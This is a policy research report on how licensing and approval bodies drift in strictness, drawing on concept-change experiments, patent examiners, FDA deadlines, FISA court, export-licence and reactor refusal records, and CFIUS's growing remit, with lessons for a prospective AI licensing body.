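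Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because few blue dots are left to miss, so they say "blue" less.

Being told that they were raising too many false alarms made Lyu's participants hold back. A licensing body's reviewers would not get that message, because the body rarely learns about its wrongful refusals.

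Lyu and colleagues propose mixing a few cases with known answers into an expert's ordinary work and giving feedback on those. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well occasional feedback works. The remedy could also overcorrect, which in a licensing body would mean approving unsafe products.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Levari widened the range of the rare category as it became rarer, so that borderline items kept the same relative position. Concept change shrank or disappeared, which suggests that people judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen lately. A licensing body could therefore also try to keep its reviewers' standards steady by showing them old applications that were plainly dangerous, though nobody seems to have tested this on real reviewers.

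### Replications, and professionals who didn't shift

The dot result has held up in other laboratories, but the evidence on complicated judgements is thinner. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) copied the design of the research-proposal study with 138 German students, who judged whether short descriptions of behaviour were signs of mental illness. As clear cases became rare, the students counted more of the other descriptions as illness. The effect was small, with p = 0.02, and the researchers estimated that their experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting it. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, older people shifted less than younger ones on both colours and ethical judgements, partly, it seems, because they tended to repeat their previous answers. Licensing officials will mostly be older than students,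 so their standards may shift less than the student results suggest.

A 2022 study of 419 young women found that as pictures of thin bodies became more common, participants called more in-between bodies overweight. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that re-runs published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and failed to replicate the result. Its coefficient was 0.53, which was not statistically significant, compared with 3.85 in the original. The organisation's researchers don't regard this as strong evidence against the effect. Both experiments rarely showed the bodies that people found hardest to classify, so the smaller one probably had too few participants to detect a shift.

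Professionals are the most relevant group, and the evidence on them supports the idea least. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 21 medical professionals and 25 novices to pick out blast cells, an abnormal type that often indicates leukaemia, from pictures of white blood cells. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. Without feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly. With feedback, both became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, the professionals less so than the novices. The experiment divided participants so that each comparison rested on 9 to 13 people, and it could easily have missed a small shift.

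The same paper reviews other work in which people search for rare targets, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. In such tasks, people who get feedback or know how rare the target is usually miss more of the targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results, found that this shift is larger with feedback and with a bigger drop in prevalence.

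For a licensing body, where the "target" is an unsafe product, concept change therefore leads to more wrongful refusals, and the low-prevalence effect leads to more wrongful approvals. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think that concept change is strongest when people have no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard to apply. A reviewer who asks whether an AI model poses an "unacceptable risk" is in roughly that position, unlike one who checks whether the model scored above a set line on a biological-weapons test.

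Automated reviewers might behave differently again. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a similar task, with correct labels, and made one category rare. The network drifted towards the common category and missed 39% of the rare items while classifying all the common ones correctly. This is weak evidence about modern language models, which are far more complex. But a system trained to minimise its total errors gains little from getting rare cases right, so an agency that used one to screen applications would need to check whether it neglected them.

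### Patent examiners

Researchers cannot reassign a regulator's cases to run an experiment, but the US Patent and Trademark Office's normal way of assigning applications comes close to one. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough for a patent. Each application goes to a group of examiners who handle that technology, and many supervisors then assign applications within the group without regard to merit, for instance by the last digit of the serial number. So if two examiners in a group grant very different shares of their applications, the likely reason is a difference between the examiners.

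*Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) examines about 10,000 patent applications from January 2001. More experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions, granted more patents, and more often granted them without an initial rejection. An inventor's chances therefore depended partly on which examiner reviewed the application.

Experience could have this effect because strict examiners leave, because people relax with age, or because senior staff have less time. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman tested the last explanation in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Each promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets per application. When a mid-grade examiner gets 20 hours for an application, one two or three grades lower gets up to 29 and a senior examiner gets about 15. Frakes and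 Wasserman followed the same people through their promotions, so strict examiners leaving could not explain the results. As their time shrank, examiners searched less and granted more, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. In a later article, they argued that giving examiners more time would save more in litigation and other costs than it would cost.

American patent law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse, so refusing takes more work than granting, and examiners short of time tend to grant. Under a licensing law for AI, the developer would have to prove its case, and an overworked reviewer could leave the application undecided. The patent results are good evidence that time pressure changes decisions, but the direction of the change probably depends on which decision takes less effort.

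How an agency is funded also affects its standards. Since the early 1990s the Patent Office has been funded almost entirely by fees, and it collects a large part of them only after it grants a patent, when owners pay to receive the patent and later to keep it in force. Large companies pay more than small ones. In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), Frakes and Wasserman found that after the change in funding the office favoured the kinds of patent that earn it the most, which are those in technologies where owners usually renew and those that large companies apply for. The FDA's application fees, by contrast, don't depend on approval.

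The Patent Office also cannot get rid of an application by refusing it, because the applicant can refile. Frakes and Wasserman (2015) argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that this pushes an overloaded office towards granting, and found that the Patent Office over-granted most in technologies where refiling is common. Unlike Carpenter's model regulator, a patent office with a growing backlog cannot simply wait.

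Their 2016 article *Patent Office Cohorts* is perhaps the most worrying for a new agency. Examiners who joined in different years still granted patents at different rates long afterwards, which suggests that people keep the standards they learn when they arrive. If an AI licensing body hires most of its staff in its first year or two, the mood at the time, alarmed or relaxed, may last for much of their careers.

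All of these comparisons are less reliable where applications aren't assigned to examiners at random. *Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2019) found that examiners within a group often specialise in particular technologies, especially in biotechnology and chemistry, and that more specialised examiners grant patents less often. Some of the gap between two examiners may therefore reflect the applications they receive. This is less of a problem for the promotion study, which compares each examiner's decisions with his or her earlier ones.

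### Approvals just before a deadline

Patent examiners also put work off, finishing nearly half of their first substantive reports just before a deadline (Frakes and Wasserman, *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, 2020). The rushed reports mostly led to delay, because examiners had to correct them in later rounds, but there may be no later round to correct a rushed approval.

The 1992 US law that introduced application fees for drugs also brought in target dates for the FDA's reviews, originally 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. The agency could meet a target by declining to approve a drug. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that once the targets were in place, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the target dates.

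Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of acquiring the FDA's most serious warning. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise (confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because the FDA withdraws few drugs.

Two FDA economists, Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier, replied in the same journal with Robert Temple, a senior FDA physician. They said the data contained errors and that, once these were corrected, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and reran the analysis, which showed weaker associations, but they maintained that the link remained. Because there were so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result substantially,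 so the original figure of 5.5 shouldn't be quoted on its own.

The disagreement didn't affect the bunching of approvals before deadlines, and later work supports the safety finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues examined more outcomes and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li studied dates that have no legal force. Approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved in those surges later had more serious side effects.

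One objection to the 2008 study is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are the ones still waiting when the deadline arrives, and they might have caused more problems whenever they were approved. The December surge is harder to explain this way, since a drug's dangers don't depend on the calendar. But officials may not choose at random which files to finish before the holidays.

### From one reviewer to a whole agency

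The patent studies mostly compare examiners with each other, or with themselves at an earlier grade, so the effect of anything that changes everyone's standards at once, such as a new director or a court ruling, cancels out. An agency could double its strictness without changing the gap between its junior and senior staff. The laboratory studies show a whole group drifting, but each member worked alone for an hour or so, without the written precedents, colleagues or appeals that could steady a standard or turn one reviewer's odd decision into a rule that everyone follows.

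Stricter reviewers don't necessarily have a wider mandate. The students on the mock ethics board rejected more of the proposals they saw, but they couldn't demand proposals that researchers hadn't submitted. A shift in reviewers' judgement widens their mandate only if the law defines it with a word that they apply themselves, such as "dangerous". If the law defines the mandate by computing power, reviewers can become much stricter without any more models falling under it.

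An AI licensing body with a dozen applications a year would have no equivalent of the patent data. A whole team would probably work on each model, so nobody could compare similar files that went to different reviewers. AI models are also becoming more capable every year, so dangerous ones will probably become more common, whereas most of the experiments made the cases people were looking for rarer. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only once, with 22 students and coloured dots. As blue dots became more common, the students stopped calling some borderline dots blue. If licensing officials behaved the same way, they would approve models that they would have refused a few years earlier.

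## Refusal records of working approval bodies

Some approval bodies have published counts of their decisions for decades. Early and recent years are difficult to compare because the offices that count the decisions change their methods, and most bodies have several outcomes between approval and refusal. The table below starts from the earliest year that can fairly be compared with the latest.

The surveillance figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and, for 2025, the Department of Justice (2026). Most of the drug figures come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, and those for generics from Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025). The export figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, and the later ones from *Export Enforcement Measures See Big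 Jump*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The European Commission surveys the firms that certify medical devices. American fiscal years (FY) run from October to September.

| Body and outcome | Earliest comparable figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court: refused in full | 0.5% (8 of 1,485), 2016 | 1.2% (3 of 257), 2025 |
| Surveillance court: refused in part | 1.8% (26), 2016 | 5.8% (15), 2025 |
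| Surveillance court: approved with changes | 20.9% (310), 2016 | 31.9% (82), 2025 |
| FDA, priority drugs: approved at first review | 85%, FY2015 | 76%, FY2024 (preliminary) |
| FDA, standard drugs: approved at first review | 66%, FY2015 | 68%, FY2024 (preliminary) |
| FDA, novel drugs: complete response letters | no comparable count | 19, in 2025 |
| FDA, generic drugs: complete response letters | 1,414, FY2024 | 1,281, FY2025 |
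| FDA: refusals to file | about 4% of submissions, 2008–2017 | at least 1, October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Export licences: approved | 81.1% of 10,767, FY2002 | 86.0% of 41,446, FY2021 |
| Export licences: returned without action | 17.0%, FY2002 | 12.3%, FY2021 |
| Export licences: denied | 1.9%, FY2002 | 1.7%, FY2021 |
| EU medical devices: certificates per 100 applications | about 25, October 2022 | about 36, late 2024 |

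### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. It usually hears only from the government, since the target must not find out. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a privacy group's compilation of the yearly figures, lists more than 15,000 applications and no rejections from 1979 to 2002, followed by the first four rejections in 2003.

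A yearly total of zero rejections can leave out informal refusals. In a 1997 case that EPIC describes in a note, the court declined to approve an application as written and allowed the government to amend it. The government eventually moved to withdraw the application, and that year's total stayed at zero.

The court refused either none of the government's requests in 2025 or 7% of them, in whole or in part, depending on whether the count starts with final applications or drafts. The Department of Justice counts applications in their final, signed form. It filed 254, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved surveillance in all 250 after changing the orders in eight. The Administrative Office starts with drafts. It counted 257 and reported that the court changed 82, refused 15 in part and refused three entirely.

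The gap comes from a stage that outsiders don't see, which Walton (2013) described in letters to the Senate when he was the court's presiding judge. The government must submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge, who then tells the government which way he or she is leaning. The government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the request. If it drops the request after a warning, the Administrative Office records a denial but the Department of Justice records nothing.

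Walton also reported that the court caused substantive changes to 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013. His count includes changes to the facts the government supplied, which the Administrative Office leaves out, so it isn't comparable with the 31.9% in the table. He acknowledged that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court had caused it, could be a judgment call. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology magazine, that the number was practically useless unless people knew what the push-back consisted of.

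The same letters also gave critics something to cite. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could look like the two were working closely together. In the same sentence, Walton added that there might be as few as one or two meetings a month. One would expect frequent meetings whether the court helps the government overcome the court's objections or keeps raising objections.

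The share of applications the court refused in whole or part rose from 2.3% in 2016 to 5.2% in 2017. It has stayed between about 4% and 7% since then, while the number of applications has fallen by more than four-fifths. The share approved with changes rose from about 21% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. That increase is too large to attribute to chance if the applications are independent, but they may not be, because one investigation can produce several similar applications.

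emptywheel's *The FISA Court Rejected Far More Applications Last Year* (2018), on a national-security blog, suggested that the government was asking to use new techniques, such as searching phones or hacking, and that the judges were attaching privacy conditions to them. A ruling from January 2025, which the ODNI (the Office of the Director of National Intelligence) published, fits this explanation. The FBI wanted to use a classified technique. The court appointed an outside lawyer to advise it and refused, because the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor.

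In 2016 and 2017 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, and the department conceded that at least two of the four had lacked a sufficient basis. The FBI then tightened its checks. Better applications should have lowered the refusal rate, but it didn't fall, perhaps because the government had stopped making routine requests or because the judges had grown stricter.

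A researcher with security clearance could probably tell these explanations apart. Walton mentions that the court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes for each application. A second judge could rule on a random sample of old drafts without seeing the first outcome, with renewals separated from new targets and familiar techniques from novel ones. Finding wrongful approvals also requires checking the facts, because a judge who sees only the government's account cannot refuse an application over an error that the account conceals. In 2020 the inspector general examined 29 approved applications, could not find the supporting file for four, and found errors or unsupported statements in the other 25. The Justice Department later judged only two of the errors material.

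### Drug applications

The FDA no longer declares applications "not approvable". Instead, it sends a complete response letter listing the problems for the company to fix before it applies again. It also publishes the share of drugs that it approved in the first review cycle, with no such letter. Drugs that promise a significant improvement in treatment get priority review, which is faster than standard review.

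For priority drugs, the first-cycle share fell from 85% to 76% between FY2015 and FY2024, but it ranged from 69% to 89% in between, so the fall may not mean much. For standard drugs, it fell from 66% to 50% in FY2020, when the pandemic had stopped many factory inspections, then rose to 68%.

In its summary, the FDA describes the latest of these percentages as shares of the applications filed, but in the text beside its chart it describes the priority figure as a share of the applications approved. The difference between the two measures can be large. In a 2014 *JAMA* paper, Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA followed 302 applications for novel drugs from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved 151 at the first attempt and 71 after a resubmission, and had not approved the other 80 by the end of the study. First-cycle approvals were thus 50% of the applications and 68% of the approved drugs.

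If the FDA's percentages are shares of approved drugs, they leave out every drug the agency never approved and make the most recent year look better than it was. A drug that got a complete response letter in 2025 has had little time to win approval, so it isn't counted yet. The one-year jump for standard drugs from 56% to 68% may shrink as those drugs are resubmitted and approved.

In 2025 the FDA's drug centre sent 19 complete response letters for 18 novel drugs. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) reports an analysis by RBC Capital Markets, which found that the approval rate fell from an average of about 87% to 73% in the third quarter. Complete response letters rose to 15%, and missed deadlines rose from 4% to 11%. The rise in missed deadlines corresponds to about half of the 14-point fall in approvals, and the analysts linked the delays to strain inside the agency.

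Others suspected that the FDA had changed its standard. *User Fee Goal Dates*, from the drug-industry news service Pink Sheet, reported that three regenerative medicines had received complete response letters in one month, and that the FDA appeared to be going back on earlier agreements about accelerated approval. An applicant that had designed its trials around such an agreement could not have anticipated the refusal. In the models of approval, this would correspond to a regulator withdrawing its commitment to a standard.

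In the six months to 31 March 2026, companies filed 90 applications for new drugs and biological products with the FDA, and the agency approved 59, according to its *Real Time Report*. Companies had filed most of the 59 before the period began, so the ratio of 66% is not an approval rate.

The count of 90 also excludes refusals to file. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA can refuse to file it if it is not complete enough to review. Between its December and March reports, the FDA lowered its total of new drug applications for the last quarter of 2025 by two, because one company had withdrawn its application and the agency had refused to file another's. Refused applications are therefore missing from both the denominator and the list of decisions. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that the FDA refused to file about 4% of some 2,500 submissions between 2008 and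 2017.

Generic drugs have a very different record. In FY2025 the FDA fully approved 689 of them and sent 1,281 complete response letters, down from 1,414 the year before. Only 19.9% of the approved generics were approved in the first review cycle. The maker of a generic has to show that its product matches an existing drug but doesn't have to repeat the large clinical trials, so a weak application costs it much less. Carpenter and Ting's model predicts more refusals where applying is cheap. But generic and new drugs differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

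Advice from the agency may also raise the approval rate. Under a review model called the "Program", the FDA talks to applicants more while it reviews novel drugs. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications* reports higher first-cycle approval rates under this model. Companies may have fixed their problems in time, or reviewers may have found it harder to turn a company down after months of discussion with it.

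In September 2025 the FDA began publishing its complete response letters, so researchers can now sort refusals by reason, such as weak evidence, a failed factory inspection, or a trial design that the FDA had previously accepted. A rise in refusals over previously accepted designs would be good evidence that the FDA's standard had changed. Researchers could not tell from the letters alone whether applicants had improved.

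### Export licences

Companies need a licence from BIS to export many goods with military uses. The bureau can approve an application, deny it, or return it without action, usually because the exporter did not send enough information in time.

BIS has rarely denied applications throughout this period. It denied 206 of 10,767 in FY2002 and, according to Export Law Blog, 321 of about 31,000 in 2014, or 1%. The denial rate was 1.2% in FY2020, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise*, and 1.7% in FY2021. BIS has always returned many more applications than it denied, though the share returned fell from 17% in FY2002 to 12% in FY2021.

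Approvals rose over the same period, partly because the government began moving many military items from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's in 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported an average of 1,700 approvals a month before the first transfer and 2,991 in the 13 months to June 2021. By FY2021, nearly a third of the applications it processed were for transferred items. We can't tell from such an increase whether officials became more lenient or exporters more careful.

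The overall rate also doesn't show how difficult cases fare. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that the government approved 69.9% of applications involving China in FY2022 and denied or returned the other 30.1%. These applications took 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications.

BIS was supposed to presume denial for exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* found that it approved about 69% of the 169 applications, denied two and returned 48. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that whether an analyst includes returned applications can skew the approval rate. Excluding them raises Huawei's rate from about 69% to about 98%.

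The State Department, which licenses weapons, shows an even wider gap between formal and informal refusals. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025), it denied three of nearly 3,000 applications for exports to South Korea, approved about 82% and returned nearly all the rest. (The article puts the returned share at 28%, which cannot be right, since the two would add up to 110%.)

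For 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives about 30,500 applications and an average processing time of 62 days, up from 23 days in FY2020. Its main text doesn't say how many applications the bureau approved, denied or returned. The bureau calls 62 days expeditious because the law allows 90, but a company may lose its customer to another seller while it waits, and no table counts a licence that arrives too late as a refusal.

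That document also accuses the previous administration of "rubber-stamping". It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, the bureau's blacklist, while the bureau granted only 16 new ones from April to December 2025. The explanation is fairly clear, since the new leadership says it changed the standard. But the comparison is between four years and nine months, and it omits the number of applicants in each period. Exporters may have stopped applying after reading about the change.

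Separating these explanations would require each application's destination, product, value, waiting time and outcome. Congress has begun to receive something close to this for the most sensitive cases. Under a 2025 law, BIS must report the applicant, recipient, item, value and decision. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) adds that the reports are exempt from public disclosure and cover only some recipients. A lawyer it quotes advised companies to consider whether a sale is worth the scrutiny from Congress. If they take this advice, the reporting requirement will change the data, because companies will not file some of the applications most likely to cause trouble.

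### Medical devices in Europe

Notified bodies, the firms that certify medical devices in the European Union, have worked under stricter rules since 2021. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under those rules and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. By late 2024 the totals in the Commission's survey were roughly 28,000 applications and 10,000 certificates.

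Most of the 18,000 applications without certificates were still in the queue rather than refused, because a certificate often takes more than a year. A 2023 law had also brought in a rush of applications by giving makers of older devices until May 2024 to apply if they wanted extra time to keep selling them. The ratio of certificates to applications rose, but it mainly measures how fast the firms are clearing their backlog.

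In the surveys, notified bodies also report why they refuse applications. The usual reasons are that the device is outside the types the body is authorized to assess, the application is incomplete, or the manufacturer has put the product in the wrong category. None of these is a finding that the device is unsafe. A manufacturer whose device is outside one body's field can apply to another, so the same device may be recorded first as a refusal and later as a certificate.

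The rules limit shopping around by barring a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requiring it to tell a new one about any earlier refusal. Regulators have also encouraged manufacturers and notified bodies to talk before and during the assessment, so some unsuitable applications are probably never submitted. To tell whether notified bodies are strict or merely good at advising their customers, one would have to track each device from one notified body to the next and find out which devices were modified after a refusal and which were only taken elsewhere.

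In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested approval more directly by posing as the makers of an invented hip implant with the same kind of flaw as one its maker had recalled. A Czech notified body indicated that the implant would pass. This shows that a bad device could get through, which published certificates and refusals would not have revealed, though one such test cannot measure how often that happens.

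### Reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refuses reactor licences so rarely that a percentage would be meaningless. The best-known case is Byron, a plant in Illinois that Commonwealth Edison had nearly finished building. In January 1984 one of the NRC's licensing boards refused it an operating licence, the first time a board had done so. The board said it had no confidence in how the company supervised its contractors' work.

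Byron's refusal lasted about nine months. In May an appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the company had inspectors recheck the contractors' work. The licensing board was satisfied, and the NRC issued a licence for low-power operation at the end of October. The formal refusal ended up working something like an FDA complete response letter.

In January 2022 the NRC denied an application that Oklo, a start-up, had filed in March 2020 to build a very small reactor in Idaho. The NRC said the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant mattered for safety. The denial was "without prejudice", meaning that Oklo could apply again, and the company began preparing a new application for a larger design.

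The NRC had also refused in 2012, when a board found that a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was ineligible under the law's limits on foreign ownership because a French state-owned company owned the applicant. The decision did not concern the design's safety.

Most unsuccessful applications are withdrawn or shelved rather than refused. Between 2007 and 2009, companies sent the NRC 18 applications for combined licences to build and run new reactors. It granted eight, covering 14 reactors. Companies withdrew or shelved the other ten, including Calvert Cliffs. Only two of the 14 licensed reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have gone into operation. Cheap natural gas and rising construction costs explain much of this, so it would be wrong to count all ten as refusals.

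Successful applications took years. Vogtle's took nearly four, from 2008 to 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for certification of its design at the end of 2016. The NRC staff finished their safety review in 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. Later in 2023, its first customers cancelled their project. Kairos Power got a construction permit for a smaller test reactor in about two years, after several years of discussing the design with the NRC.

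Two cases can't show that early talks explain Kairos's success or that too few talks explain Oklo's failure. Oklo's design may have been harder to assess, or its managers less willing to hand over information. The NRC publishes much of its correspondence with applicants, including its requests for more information. A researcher could read the correspondence on the withdrawn applications and separate those that staff had criticised heavily from those whose applicants ran out of money. With so few cases, this would be more informative than statistics.

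Applicants have withdrawn after bad reviews since the early days of nuclear power. In 1964 a California utility gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault, after the staff of the NRC's predecessor judged the site unsuitable.

An AI licensing body would probably have a record more like the NRC's than the FDA's. People would argue about individual cases, as they still do about Byron and Oklo, and the first refusal would probably be taken as a sign of the body's character for years. (Foreign-investment screening, where deals often end in withdrawal, has similar problems.)

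### Does a low rate mean capture, and a high rate overreach?

Ordinary courts have approved criminal wiretaps at an even higher rate than the surveillance court has approved its applications, though critics used to cite the surveillance court's 99% approval rate as proof that it was a rubber stamp. From 2008 to 2012, judges denied five of 13,593 applications for criminal wiretaps, according to Walton. emptywheel's *The FISA Court Is Less of a Rubber Stamp* (2017) compared the courts for 2016, when judges authorised more than 3,100 criminal wiretaps and denied two, while the surveillance court denied in full nine of its 1,752 applications of all kinds.

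The 2016 comparison is slightly unfair because the surveillance court's figure includes drafts that the government dropped, and the criminal figure does not. But Walton found that the criminal approval rate was higher even when he used the government's more flattering count for his own court. Senior prosecutors also review criminal wiretap requests before a judge sees them, and prosecutors who apply regularly know what judges want. A refusal rate near zero is therefore evidence of capture only to the extent that a captured body is more likely to produce it than an honest one, and the difference may be small.

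Huawei looks like a better case for the critics, because officials mostly approved licences despite a presumption of denial. They may have given in to American suppliers, or they may have thought that a chip for an ordinary phone posed no danger. To tell which, it would help to know what the licences covered and whether officials treated similar goods from large and small exporters the same way.

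Frequent refusals don't prove overreach either. For generic drugs, the FDA sent almost twice as many complete response letters as approvals in FY2025, but that is little evidence of overreach unless we know why it sent them. If it sent a letter because a factory was contaminated, it was doing its job. Even with the 30% of Chinese applications that BIS denied or returned, we can't conclude that it overreached without knowing what the other 70% contained.

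Of the 151 novel drugs that the FDA turned down at first in the Sacks study, it later approved 71, after a median delay of 435 days. Critics could say that patients waited more than a year for drugs that were good all along, and the agency could reply that the companies used the time to fix the problems. The resubmitted files would help to show which is right. If a company submitted a new trial or a corrected dose, the refusal probably achieved something. If a new reviewer approved the same data, the refusal looks more like a mistake, although the approval might be the mistake. The Byron refusal is a mixed case because the second inspection found nothing bad enough to keep the plant closed, but the board could not have known that from the company's own records.

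A big change in the rate is more informative than its level if the applicants stayed the same. Licences for blacklisted companies fell so steeply in 2025 that a change of policy is the obvious cause. Whether the new policy is overreach or the old one was capture depends on what exporters were allowed to sell and what the buyers did with it, and the number of licences shows neither.

### Applications never made and harms avoided

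All of these records cover only submitted applications. For about three decades before 2007, American utilities hardly ever asked the NRC for permission to build new reactors, so it had almost no such requests to refuse. Some utilities did not apply because they feared the licensing process, others because demand for electricity had slowed or interest rates made a reactor too expensive. Researchers would have to interview companies or find their internal plans to tell how many projects the NRC had stopped before anyone applied.

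The harms that a refusal prevents are even harder to count, though a comparison with another country sometimes helps. Several dozen countries allowed thalidomide while Frances Kelsey was still asking for more data, and the roughly 10,000 children born with defects there gave Americans a fair idea of what she had prevented. No such comparison exists for Oklo's small reactor. If the surveillance court refuses a wiretap, neither the intended target nor anyone who might have been harmed as a result learns of the refusal.

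## Case histories of approval bodies whose remit grew or shrank

Yearly counts cover only the cases a body had power over at the time. Tracing how that power changed requires following particular bodies over decades and identifying who made each change. The remits of American foreign investment screening and American research ethics boards both grew a great deal, in different ways. Two later reforms, one to the ethics boards' rules and one to the law on medical software, were meant to narrow what such bodies oversee.

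### Foreign investment: what Congress added

President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries had large sums to invest abroad. It brought together officials from several departments to monitor foreign investment, but it could not stop a deal.

In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley chip maker. The Reagan administration objected, and Fairchild called off the sale. The next year Congress passed the Exon–Florio amendment, which let the president block a foreign takeover if there was credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security and no other law could deal with the danger. Reagan gave the job of investigating to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Companies could choose whether to notify it.

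In 2006 the committee allowed Dubai Ports World, a state-owned company, to take over commercial operations at six American ports. After a public outcry, the company sold the operations to an American buyer. Congress responded in 2007 with the second law, which gave the committee its own statutory basis, added factors for the president to consider, and required officials to certify to Congress that the deals they cleared left no security concern unresolved.

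The third law, passed in 2018 because of worries about Chinese investment, expanded the committee's remit the most. It gave the committee power over purchases and leases of land near sensitive sites. It also covered minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake came with inside information or a say in decisions. Some notifications became compulsory, and the fine for failing to notify was up to $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater.

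Each of these laws followed a deal or series of deals that lawmakers thought officials had been too weak to stop. None was passed in response to a complaint that the committee had wrongly blocked something, as we would expect if people notice wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals.

### What the committee reached by interpretation

The executive branch made other changes without waiting for Congress.

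| Year | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Committee to monitor foreign investment | President |
| 1988 | Power to block foreign takeovers | Congress |
| 2006 | Approval that the committee can reopen | Committee |
| 2007 | Statutory basis and more oversight | Congress |
| 2018 | Land, minority stakes, some compulsory filing | Congress |
| 2019 | Forced sale of a dating app | Committee |
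| 2021 | Objection to the sale of a South Korean chip maker | Committee |
| 2022 | Order listing risks to consider, such as supply chains | President |

*National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) uses "national security creep" for the whole expansion, including the parts Congress voted for. Only the steps that the committee and presidents took on their own could count as mandate creep in the narrower sense.

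Companies had volunteered for review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States because they believed its approval was final. In 2006, when the French firm Alcatel bought Lucent, an American telecoms company, the committee made them sign an agreement that let it overturn its approval if they materially failed to comply. This gave the committee continuing power over the company after the deal went ahead. The committee can now reopen an approved deal for a serious breach or a material misstatement.

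In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States made a Chinese company, Kunlun, agree to sell its stake in Grindr, a dating app. The law had covered foreign control of American companies since 1988, so the committee needed only a broader interpretation of national security that included the private lives of the app's users. It gave no public explanation, though press reports suggested that officials feared the Chinese government could obtain the personal data of people who worked for the US government. The committee had begun considering personal data before Congress mentioned sensitive data in the 2018 law. In January 2018, seven months before that law, the Chinese payments firm Ant Financial gave up buying MoneyGram after failing to satisfy the committee about customers' data.

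The committee stretched its remit further with Magnachip, a chipmaker with factories and research in South Korea and no employees, sales operations or tangible assets in the United States. When a Chinese private equity firm agreed to buy it for $1.4 billion in 2021, neither side notified the committee, which then asked them to file and refused to clear the sale. The committee apparently based its authority on Magnachip's incorporation in Delaware, its New York stock listing and a Delaware subsidiary, according to Eichensehr and Hwang. The parties withdrew in December, before the president had issued any order, so no court reviewed the committee's reading of "U.S. business".

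None of this clearly defied Congress. The statute doesn't define national security precisely, and its list of factors includes any others that the president or the committee "may determine to be appropriate". Lawmakers also kept asking for more screening. In the terms of delegation theory, the committee was moving towards Congress's preferences, so lawmakers had little reason to rein it in.

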